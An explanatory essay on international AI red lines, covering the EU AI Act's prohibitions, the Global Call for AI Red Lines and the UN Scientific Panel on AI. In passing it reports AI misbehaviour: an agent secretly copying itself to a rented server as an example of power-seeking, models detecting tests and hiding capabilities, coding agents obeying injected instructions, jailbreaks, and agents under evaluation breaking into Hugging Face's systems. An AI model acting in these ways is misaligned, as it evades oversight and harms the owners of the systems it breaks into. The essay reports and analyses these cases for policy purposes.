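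Leicht would have middle powers work on deployment, meaning how people and organisations in their own countries use AI. They could invest in defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and prepare for the loss of jobs and income to foreign AI companies. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Dean Ball argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting advanced AI to their governments and economies.

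Schwab and colleagues tested part of this argument by examining the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no leading developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions on uses were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on capabilities.

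These findings support Leicht's view that middle powers have little influence over developers. They also show how much such countries could still do at home. Schwab and colleagues argue that these countries can close many of the gaps before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit. This advice suits social scoring and medicine, but it is less reassuring for pathogens, because a country with excellent hospitals and vaccines may still suffer badly in a pandemic that starts elsewhere. Oladimeji raises a different objection, that countries like Nigeria must first get into the discussion before others settle the rules without them.

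### Chatham House: prepare for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues share much of Leicht's pessimism. The United States and China put national advantage first, middle powers want access to the technology, and companies hold most of the information regulators would need. The paper concludes that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over a system, makes inaction unacceptable. In a crisis, leaders have less time and opponents find it harder to block a decision. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster and the financial crisis of 2007–08 both led to new international rules.

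The paper acknowledges that a crisis does not guarantee good rules, citing the disjointed response to COVID-19. It therefore recommends preparing treaty texts with agreed red lines in advance and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. The opportunity may be brief, and governments with a text ready can use it before attention shifts.

Drafting rules in advance is sensible whether or not a crisis later persuades governments to adopt them. Relying on a crisis to persuade them is much riskier, because it could be the very event the rules should have prevented. Financial regulators could rebuild after the 2008 crisis, but a nuclear war started by a faulty AI system might leave nobody able to negotiate.

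### A test of four questions

The arguments on both sides suggest four questions to ask about any use of AI.

1. Does the harm cross borders? If it doesn't, other countries have less reason to interfere and the objection from differing values is stronger.
2. Does rivalry reward the use? If it does, states will want proof that their rivals are also holding back.
3. Can the harm be undone? If it can, governments can afford to experiment and wait for evidence.
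4. Can one state stop the harm alone? If it can, a national law may be enough.

*What should be internationalised in AI governance?* uses somewhat different factors: harm across borders, relocation to avoid rules, unequal capacity to govern, and the need for national systems to work together. These factors suit decisions about many kinds of cooperation, including technical standards. A decision about whether to forbid a use should depend more on whether rivals gain from it and whether anyone can repair the damage.

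| Use | Crosses borders? | Rewarded by rivalry? | Can be undone? | One state can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | Yes | Possibly | No | No |
| Help with making a pathogen | Yes | Indirectly | No | No |
| Social scoring inside one country | Mostly no | Hardly | Partly | Yes, if its government wants to |
| Medical diagnosis | Rarely | Hardly | Often | Yes |

**Nuclear launch.** The case for an international rule is very strong. Guterres told the Security Council that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans alone. Each nuclear power controls only its own arsenal, and its neighbours would suffer from its mistakes. It is harder to judge whether rivalry would push states to let AI launch their missiles. A state gains little from doing so, because a false alarm could start a war that destroys it. It might still take that risk if it feared that a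 surprise attack would kill everyone entitled to give the order. If that fear is weak, public promises may be enough, as in the second version of the game. If it is strong, each side will want proof that the other is keeping its promise, but neither will be keen to show a rival how its launch systems work. The rule would mainly need the nine nuclear-armed states to join.

**Pathogens.** Amodei proposed to the Security Council that all countries agree to prohibit the use of AI to develop biological weapons, as an example of a narrow agreement that everyone could support. The test favours such a rule because an epidemic can spread worldwide and a would-be attacker can use a model from another country. But the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop these weapons by any means, so a ban on using AI to do so would add little. Requiring developers to stop their models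 from giving such help would add more, but it would be harder to agree on because the same knowledge is valuable in medicine and companies gain by releasing more capable models sooner than their rivals. The four questions show that states need a common rule, but they don't determine how much useful help with biology states should give up for it.

**Social scoring.** The test is a poor guide to social scoring. It suggests that national law should be enough, because a government that rates its own citizens mostly harms people inside its borders and could stop whenever it chose. A later government could also delete the scores and restore people's benefits, though it could not undo the years they spent without them. But national law is little help when the government itself does the scoring, and the victims may have no other way to object. Human rights treaties exist largely for this situation,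 and they limit what states do to their own people even if no harm crosses a border. Readers who give more weight to individual rights than to national self-government will want an international ban, while others will leave the matter to each country.

**Medical diagnosis.** Health regulators already decide which medical products doctors may use, and they can do the same for AI. A wrong diagnosis can kill a patient, but a regulator can withdraw the system before it harms many more. Countries have good reasons to experiment, since some have plenty of doctors and others have very few. A small country may lack the staff to test a complex model and would benefit from other countries' test results and reports of failures, but it can use those without a treaty on which systems to permit.

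Some uses are difficult because the state that could stop the harm is not the one that suffers it. The OpenAI agent in Australia is one example, and surveillance of foreigners is a more serious one. If an American or Chinese agency used AI to sort through the private messages of people in Brazil, the harm would cross a border, the agency's country would gain an advantage over its rivals, and nobody could make the agency forget what it had learned. Brazil could improve its encryption but could not stop the agency. On all four questions, this use needs an international rule at least as much as AI help with pathogens does. But it is much less likely to get one, because the two leading AI powers would each have to give up a valuable source of intelligence.

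## Writing down what is forbidden and what is allowed

Brazil and the United States could both support a ban on "mass surveillance" and still disagree about whether an American agency may sort through Brazilians' private messages. The agency might argue that it is looking only for terrorists and that a targeted search is not mass surveillance. Unless the ban defines the term, the agency can continue the searches and claim to comply.

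Whoever drafts a rule has to decide whether to restrict a use or a capability, whether any condition lifts the ban, which exceptions to make, and how serious the conduct must be before the rule applies. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, illustrates the first choice with a rule against impersonation. A use restriction would forbid people to use AI to impersonate someone. A capability restriction would require developers to build systems that never claim to be a real person, whatever the user asks. That would hinder a fraudster who ignores the law, but it would also stop a language teacher from having a chatbot play a shopkeeper. An exception for role play would let the teacher do this, but the fraudster could then get around the restriction by claiming to be rehearsing a scene.

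Thresholds are just as difficult to set. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting of leading AI scientists in Beijing, proposes that no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Even a chemistry textbook increases that ability a little, so the rule needs a definition of "substantially". Testers can estimate the increase by comparing how well two groups do on a harmless substitute task, one with the model and the other with only the internet. Governments would still have to agree on how large a difference to allow.

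A numerical threshold is easier to apply, but it may measure the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer then faces stricter duties. Developers can count operations fairly easily, but they keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold.

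The post on the OECD's website recommends describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. It tries this approach on "power-seeking" by AI systems, which the Beijing scientists also wanted to forbid. One possible definition of power-seeking is an action that leaves the system much more able to achieve its goals in future. That covers secretly copying itself to a rented server, but it might also cover installing a statistics program because a user asked for a better analysis.

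### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act was the first law anywhere to draw red lines for AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission proposed four prohibitions, and legislators adopted eight in 2024, in Article 5 of the Act. They have applied since 2 February 2025.

| What Article 5 forbids | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|
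| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions | Only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour | Only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to |
| Social scoring | Only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate |
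| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building face recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or security cameras | Only if the scraping is untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, or some police work |
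| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Allowed for three purposes, under the safeguards described below |

Each of these prohibitions has a condition or an exception. The ban on social scoring shows why. If a bank uses AI to rate customers and refuses a loan to a woman who failed to repay earlier ones, the Act will usually allow it, because her past conduct is closely related to the loan. The city would break the rule, however, if it refused her child a school place because of the same score. A ban on all scoring of people's behaviour would have been simpler, but it would also have stopped ordinary credit checks.

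This precision still leaves borderline cases uncertain. Courts will have to decide which contexts are unrelated and which treatment is disproportionate. *Prohibited practices*, an overview from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, relies on European Commission guidelines, which do not bind the courts. The word "solely" is another weak point, because a police force that adds one relevant fact to a personality profile can argue that its prediction no longer rests on the profile alone.

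Article 5 also leaves some serious uses of AI unbanned, such as searching people's messages for forbidden opinions. Any limit on this kind of censorship would have to come from other laws, like those protecting free expression.

### Live face recognition by the police

The ban on live biometric identification applies when police use a system to recognise people at a distance, in a place open to the public, as events happen, for example with face recognition through street cameras. Companies may still sell these systems, because the ban covers only their use by law enforcement. Other rules apply to shops that scan their customers' faces and to police who search recorded footage later.

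**The exceptions.** Police may use live identification only when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
2. to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
3. to find or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex to the Act, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

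Even then, they may use it only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must weigh the harm they hope to prevent against the effects on everyone's rights, and limit how long the search lasts, what area it covers and whom it targets.

A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case the police may start without approval, but they must ask for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. The police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand and normally register the system in an EU database. They may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the system's output alone.

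Each member state decides by law which of these exceptions, if any, its police may use, and it may set stricter limits. Without such a law, its police may not use live identification at all.

Police could therefore get approval to look for an abducted child in a railway station, but not to list everyone at a demonstration. They also could not get approval to look for a pickpocket, because the annex does not list that crime. A terrorist suspect who may be at the demonstration is a more difficult case, because the system has to scan thousands of other people's faces to find the suspect's. The exceptions also give governments a reason to install the cameras and software, which a later government could use more widely by changing or ignoring the law.

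A complete ban would avoid that danger and would be easier to enforce, since anyone who found a working system would know that the police had broken the rule. But the police could then not use such a system to help abducted children or victims of attacks. The EU's compromise is reasonable if judges examine each request properly, but it gives less protection where judges do as the police ask, and an international version would need to allow for that.

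### The ban on "nudification" apps

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two more prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act in July 2026, and they began to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). One covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexual activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. The other covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

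The first of these is narrower than the "outright ban" that Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through Parliament, called it in *AI Act*, a European Parliament press release. A provider may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make such material. The provider of any other system breaks the rule only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes and the system also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Users break the rule only if they set out to make the material.

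Companies may therefore develop a general image generator that can draw naked people, as the law's preamble expressly states, but they may not release it without protection against abuse. This rule is a useful compromise between restricting a use and restricting a capability, because it takes effect before anyone is harmed and still leaves artists and doctors a working tool.

Its threshold also rises as methods improve, because the preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the best current methods and demonstrably prevent abuse or make it sufficiently unlikely. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Companies will therefore have to do more over time without any change to the law, and will find it harder to know in advance whether they have done enough.

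The exceptions cover cases that a simple ban would prohibit by mistake. Virtual fitting rooms remain lawful if they expose nothing intimate, and doctors may use AI on images of an unconscious patient for diagnosis and treatment. The law excludes cartoons and lets people change the background of an existing intimate picture, as long as they expose nothing more. Police may generate abuse material for an investigation where national law permits it. Testers may try to make a system produce such material, because a company could not otherwise legally check whether its safeguards work.

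The rule can also miss web pages that direct people to nudification apps. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification app beside the member's biography or portrait. The owner of such a page may neither supply nor use an AI system, in which case the ban would not apply.

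Shultz and colleagues also want the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. The developer of such a model can try to avoid responsibility by arguing that the abuser made significant technical changes. The abuser may also have no duties under the AI Act, because its definition of a user with legal duties excludes private, non-professional activity. The case would then have to be handled under criminal law. The Commission is consulting on guidelines for the new bans until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The guidelines could clear up some of these doubts.

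### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The EU's bans apply in 27 countries. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025 as the UN General Assembly met in New York, asks all governments to agree on bans by the end of 2026. Its signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed as an individual.

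The organisers do not endorse any particular wording, and say that scientists and diplomats should settle it together. Their examples still need much work. One would forbid systems that are more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. Because the rule requires both the capability and the use, somebody could manipulate millions of voters without breaking it if their system was only as persuasive as a good advertising agency. Another would forbid the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. That threshold makes sense, but a developer would have to know how quickly the world's defenders work to apply it.

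The campaign held six workshops in five countries, with participants from governments, AI companies and civil society. The same six areas came up at each:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

The organisers say these areas came up independently, which is encouraging, but people who accept an invitation to discuss red lines are likely to share many concerns already. Turning the six headings into rules would also require much more agreement.

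The campaign suggested that states endorse some first red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026 and move towards treaty negotiations by the end of the year. By early December, neither the General Assembly nor a group of willing governments appears to have called for such negotiations. The Assembly committee's vote on AI in November concerned the UN's own role, and the US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons predates the appeal. So far the campaign has led to meetings with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but apparently to no commitments from their governments.

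### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

If many countries already had similar national bans, diplomats could build a treaty from them. Schwab and colleagues looked for such bans in their August 2026 study of twenty jurisdictions. Five researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills that governments had published by 30 July. They worked from the original texts and asked outside experts to check the findings for each jurisdiction. In the 101 documents that dealt with general-purpose AI or its particular risks, they found 127 prohibitions and sorted them by target:

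- 90 forbid a use;
- 24 forbid a capability;
- 13 forbid an outcome, meaning a harmful result regardless of the system's design or anyone's intention.

Only one prohibition concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned offensive cyber capability. About half of the prohibitions on uses were in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. No prohibition included a capability threshold at which it would take effect.

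Jurisdictions worried about the same danger wrote very different rules, so a system could satisfy one and break another. On loss of control, for example, ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks government agencies about limits on self-replication and about switches that can stop a system immediately. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, while the EU's code of practice specifies when developers should not proceed.

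These numbers exclude the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based. Schwab and colleagues left out military and national security rules because governments often keep them secret, which makes it impossible to tell whether a rule doesn't exist or just hasn't been published. They also excluded companies' voluntary commitments and court judgments. The twenty jurisdictions are not a random sample, and some of the 127 prohibitions are in bills that may never pass.

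Ordinary criminal law in these countries covers hacking by any method, including with AI. The study found no ban on offensive cyber capability, but it counted general laws only if they were aimed at a danger particular to general-purpose AI. The countries lack a published civilian rule against building or releasing a model that is too good at hacking. Similarly, the study found only one CBRN prohibition, but countries also have general laws against these weapons.

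Lawmakers and campaigners have concentrated on different uses of AI. Only 43% of the prohibitions fall into the six areas from the workshops. Most of the surveillance bans, including several from Article 5, fall outside all six, although the campaign lists mass surveillance as an example. National legislatures have mainly adapted existing law on privacy, elections and children. For pathogens and hacking agents, negotiators would have to write much of the text themselves.

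### What testers can check before release

Whether a rule restricts a use or a capability also determines when anyone can check that developers and users are following it. Schwab and colleagues point out that testers can look for a capability before a company releases a model, but authorities can enforce a ban on a use only after someone breaks it. For example, testers can ask a model for help with a pathogen and judge its answers, but they can't tell from examining the model whether a government will later use it to score its citizens.

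A test that finds a dangerous capability is strong evidence, but a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the testers may have missed a "jailbreak", a request that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. Users keep discovering new ones. Like the Beijing statement, the post on the OECD's website would put the burden of proof on developers. It says that developers of current language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line, but argues that regulators should still require them to. It compares AI with nuclear power, where an operator must show that a plant is safe before switching it on.

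Applying that standard to every red line might keep all advanced models off the market, including the one that summarises patients' records. The standard is easier to defend for a few irreversible harms. For abuse that courts can stop and partly repair, the safeguards in the nudification ban make more sense, because they require a company to reduce the danger as far as current methods allow, but not to prove that it has disappeared.

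### A hard case: "AI must not govern people"

In November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Many people would accept that distinction, but turning it into a rule takes several attempts.

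**First draft.** *AI must not govern people.*

This seems to allow the car. It is less clear about an AI system that controls a city's traffic lights, which thousands of drivers must obey by law. It also misses a minister who signs every decree an AI system writes but reads none of them, because a human still formally governs.

**Second draft.** *No AI system may take a decision that has legal effects for a person.*

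This is closer to the language of Article 5, and it permits both the car and the traffic lights. But it forbids a tax office from paying refunds automatically, which most taxpayers would want to keep. It may also permit an AI system to rewrite the criminal code, because a general law is not a decision about a particular person. The minister can again avoid the rule by saying that he made the decision himself.

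The word "govern" covers several powers, and the tax refund example suggests that only some of them need protection. A better draft would name the powers that do and specify what a person must do for a decision to count as human.

**Third draft.**

1. *No public authority may let an AI system decide to make, change or suspend a law; to convict or imprison a person; to take away a person's vote or nationality; or to appoint or dismiss the people who supervise the system.*
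2. *An AI system has decided a matter unless an official with the time, information and authority to reject its proposal has examined the matter and given reasons.*
3. *Public authorities may use AI for other tasks within limits set by law, if officials can stop the system and anyone it harms can have a person reconsider the result.*

| Case | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
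| AI drives a car | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI controls traffic lights | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed, if officials can stop it |
| AI pays tax refunds | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed, if a person will reconsider mistakes |
| AI rewrites the criminal code | Forbidden | Perhaps allowed | Forbidden |
| A minister signs AI decrees unread | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A company's AI closes a customer's account | Unclear | Perhaps forbidden | Not covered |

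The third draft has a problem too, because inspectors would need a way to tell whether an official had examined a proposal or just signed it. They could count how often officials reject the system's proposals, but even careful officials would reject few proposals from a very accurate system. The number of cases each official handles is a better guide, since a judge who approves 300 prison sentences in a day can't have examined them properly.

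The rule also does not cover private companies. A company that runs most of a country's payments could do more damage by closing someone's account than many government departments could. Extending the rule to companies would protect that person, but it would also force small shops to have an official reason for every order their software refuses. A drafter might cover only firms whose services people cannot reasonably do without, but would then have to define which firms those are.

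The hardest question is whether voters may choose to be governed by AI. The third draft forbids this even if a large majority wants an honest machine in place of corrupt officials. A conditional version could let a legislature hand over one of the listed powers for two years, after which the power would return to human officials unless the legislature voted to renew the arrangement. That fits Amodei's remark about democratic processes better than an absolute ban. But the expiry date protects voters only if they can still refuse to renew, so the rule would also have to bar the system from any role in the campaign and from advising legislators on its own future.

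## Agreeing on the facts

Two governments may agree to forbid AI systems that give substantial help with making a pathogen, and then disagree about whether any current system does. If each relies on its own experts, the government with more to lose from the rule may be more inclined to believe that the danger is small. According to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. States can reduce this problem by setting up a shared scientific body before they bargain, as they did for climate change in 1988, four years before they signed a treaty.

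Such a body can answer questions about what a use of AI does. For example, scientists can measure how often live face recognition picks out the wrong person. They cannot tell from the error rate whether finding one abducted child justifies scanning everyone in a railway station, because people who accept the same figure may value privacy differently. Values can also affect the findings, since somebody has to choose what to measure. A study that counts the criminals caught but not the innocent people stopped will make the cameras look better than they are. But agreement on the facts narrows the dispute, because a government that opposes a rule can no longer do so by denying the harm.

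### How the UN set up its panel

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, world leaders promised a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. The Panel must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report every year and may publish shorter briefs. It "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. The resolution also limits the Panel to non-military AI, so it cannot advise on autonomous weapons or on AI in nuclear launch systems, where the case for an international rule is very strong.

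Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel's 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40, and the Assembly voted on his list in February 2026. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. All members serve in a personal capacity until 11 February 2029.

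The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China (WTOP, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and Ukraine objected to the Russian member's ties to state institutions (Particle.news, *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*). American opposition could not stop the appointments, but it may matter later because the Panel synthesises existing research and so depends heavily on what American companies and agencies publish.

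### The preliminary report of July 2026

The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The report covers seven areas.

| Area | One of the main findings |
|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, with an existing care network to treat those who needed it |
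| The economy | Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, but Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and the environment | Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code tricked AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Additional training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuade people as well as true ones |
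| Culture, autonomy and child safety | In 11 countries, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes |
| Management and governance | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few people measure whether they work |

The effects of using AI often depend on details that a simple ban would ignore. The Panel describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave hints and worked step by step did 127% better. But in a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutoring system reduced this harm. The experiment suggests allowing AI in mathematics lessons with conditions on its design, though one study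 in one country is not enough to decide what those conditions should be.

The Panel can say much less about some of the most serious uses. It reports that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that scientists still poorly understand the extent of the risk. The problems it describes with testing help explain why such questions are hard to settle. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and they sometimes detect a test and may then hide what they can do. The companies being evaluated also design most of the safety tests.

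### Evidence that may come too late

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but a study of how chatbots affect children's development would take years. The Panel calls this problem an "evidence dilemma" because the facts may become clear only when governments can no longer prevent harm.

The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes several ways to get evidence sooner. Testers can give models realistic tasks instead of quizzes, though the tasks cost more to build. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception, but outsiders would need much deeper access to closed models. Developers can also report incidents and, unless people have downloaded the model, monitor its use after release.

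Even with faster research, governments would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a government that dislikes a proposed rule can always ask to wait for next year's report. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). States could make delay harder by agreeing in advance on the finding that would bring a rule into force. For example, they could agree that developers must withhold a model if it doubles beginners' success rate at a harmless substitute for weapons work. Scientists would then only have to report the result, because governments would have made the political choice before they knew whose model it would affect.

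### Facts without recommendations

The July report contains no formal policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs argued recommendations would politicise the Panel's work on evidence. Governments that want very different rules can all use the same findings. For example, an American official who rejects global governance of AI can still accept a figure about hacking. Nobody elected the Panel's 40 members, so they have no mandate to decide how much privacy people should give up for safety.

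Scientific findings are hard to keep separate from policy recommendations in practice. The Panel writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that AI agents are a change that "demands action". It also says that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries, and calls a UN-based platform for discussion "one promising option". These statements are mild, but they are close to recommendations, and the Panel does not give the arguments against them. Readers who disagree may suspect that the members' politics have influenced the science.

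Reports without recommendations can also be too easy to ignore. A government can welcome a finding that deepfakes harm children and do nothing about it. The Panel could be more useful by comparing the likely results of different rules, without telling governments what to do. For example, it could estimate how much dangerous help with pathogens a safeguard would block, and how many legitimate questions from doctors. Governments would still have to choose, but they would know the probable consequences.

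### Doubts about the Panel's independence

States argued over the Panel's independence before creating it. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies, yet four of its members work mainly for such companies in the United States. Negotiators could not agree on detailed operating principles, so the resolution doesn't explain how the Panel should settle its rules of procedure.

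A week after the July report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They object that the Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving the amounts or conditions, and that it publishes no declarations of members' interests. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The researchers say that the missing information is not evidence of capture, but that the public should not have to take the Panel's independence on trust.

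Tucker and colleagues also criticise the report for relying heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though the Panel warns against letting developers assess their own systems. The complaint is fair for the pages on hacking, which cite Anthropic's own publications, although the browser maker Mozilla supplied some of the figures. They also think the Panel gives too much space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risks, and too little to the harms of existing systems. That seems overstated, since the report has long passages on children, languages and discrimination. But the Panel doesn't explain how it chose what it calls "some of the most pressing" issues, so readers can't tell whether the choice reflects the evidence or the members' own interests.

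Another objection is that the Panel hides disagreement among its members. Its report represents their "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The report shows how widely outside researchers disagree about AI's effect on the economy, with forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. But it doesn't show where the 40 members disagree, and knowing that would help negotiators judge how firm a finding is.

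In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These links are a good reason to demand fuller disclosure, but they do not prove that anyone changed a finding.

The UN has answered some of these doubts. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the drafting staff answer to the Panel on content. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN also states that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". These safeguards make it harder for officials to alter the scientific findings. They do less to prevent financial conflicts of interest, because a member can have a financial interest in a company without taking instructions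 from it.

### Two other ways to write a scientific report

The Panel is not the only international group that assesses AI. Governments have much longer experience with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

| | UN Scientific Panel | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | UN General Assembly | Countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley, in Britain | Two UN bodies |
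| Subject | Benefits and risks of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Climate change |
| Who decides the content | The 40 members | Independent experts, led by Bengio | Experts write the reports; governments approve the summaries |
| Time between main reports | One year | About one year | Six to seven years |

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to advise them, but the experts had full discretion over the text. The UN Panel covers a broader subject and has a stronger claim to speak to every government, because the whole Assembly could vote on its members. The two groups' reports describe many of the same dangers, including job losses and biological weapons. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two independent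 groups, because Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and the Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its claims, including the evidence dilemma.

At the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has accepted every sentence will find it hard to dismiss the findings later. But approval also gives governments a chance to weaken or delay unwelcome sentences, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A similar procedure for AI could produce a summary that the United States and China both accepted, but the models it described might be out of use by the time it was approved.

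The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a smaller role for governments, in which an advisory council would review the annual report and add footnotes. If the council could not change the main text, a government could publicly record its disagreement without removing a finding. That would suit AI better than line-by-line approval, provided the council had a short deadline.

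### Signs of health and signs of capture

The best sign that a scientific panel is working well is that negotiators on opposite sides use its figures and argue about what to do. Popularity with governments is a poor guide, because a panel can please them all by avoiding contentious subjects. A panel that is working well also corrects its own mistakes and publishes findings that embarrass its donors, its members' employers and powerful states.

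The Panel's first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, examines how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The brief is encouraging because the Panel criticised a leading developer within months of the incident, yet separated what had happened from what might happen and did not predict a severe loss of control. However, thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, according to Oweke, and criticism of OpenAI might suit its competitors. The Panel should be just as critical when the company at fault employs a Panel member.

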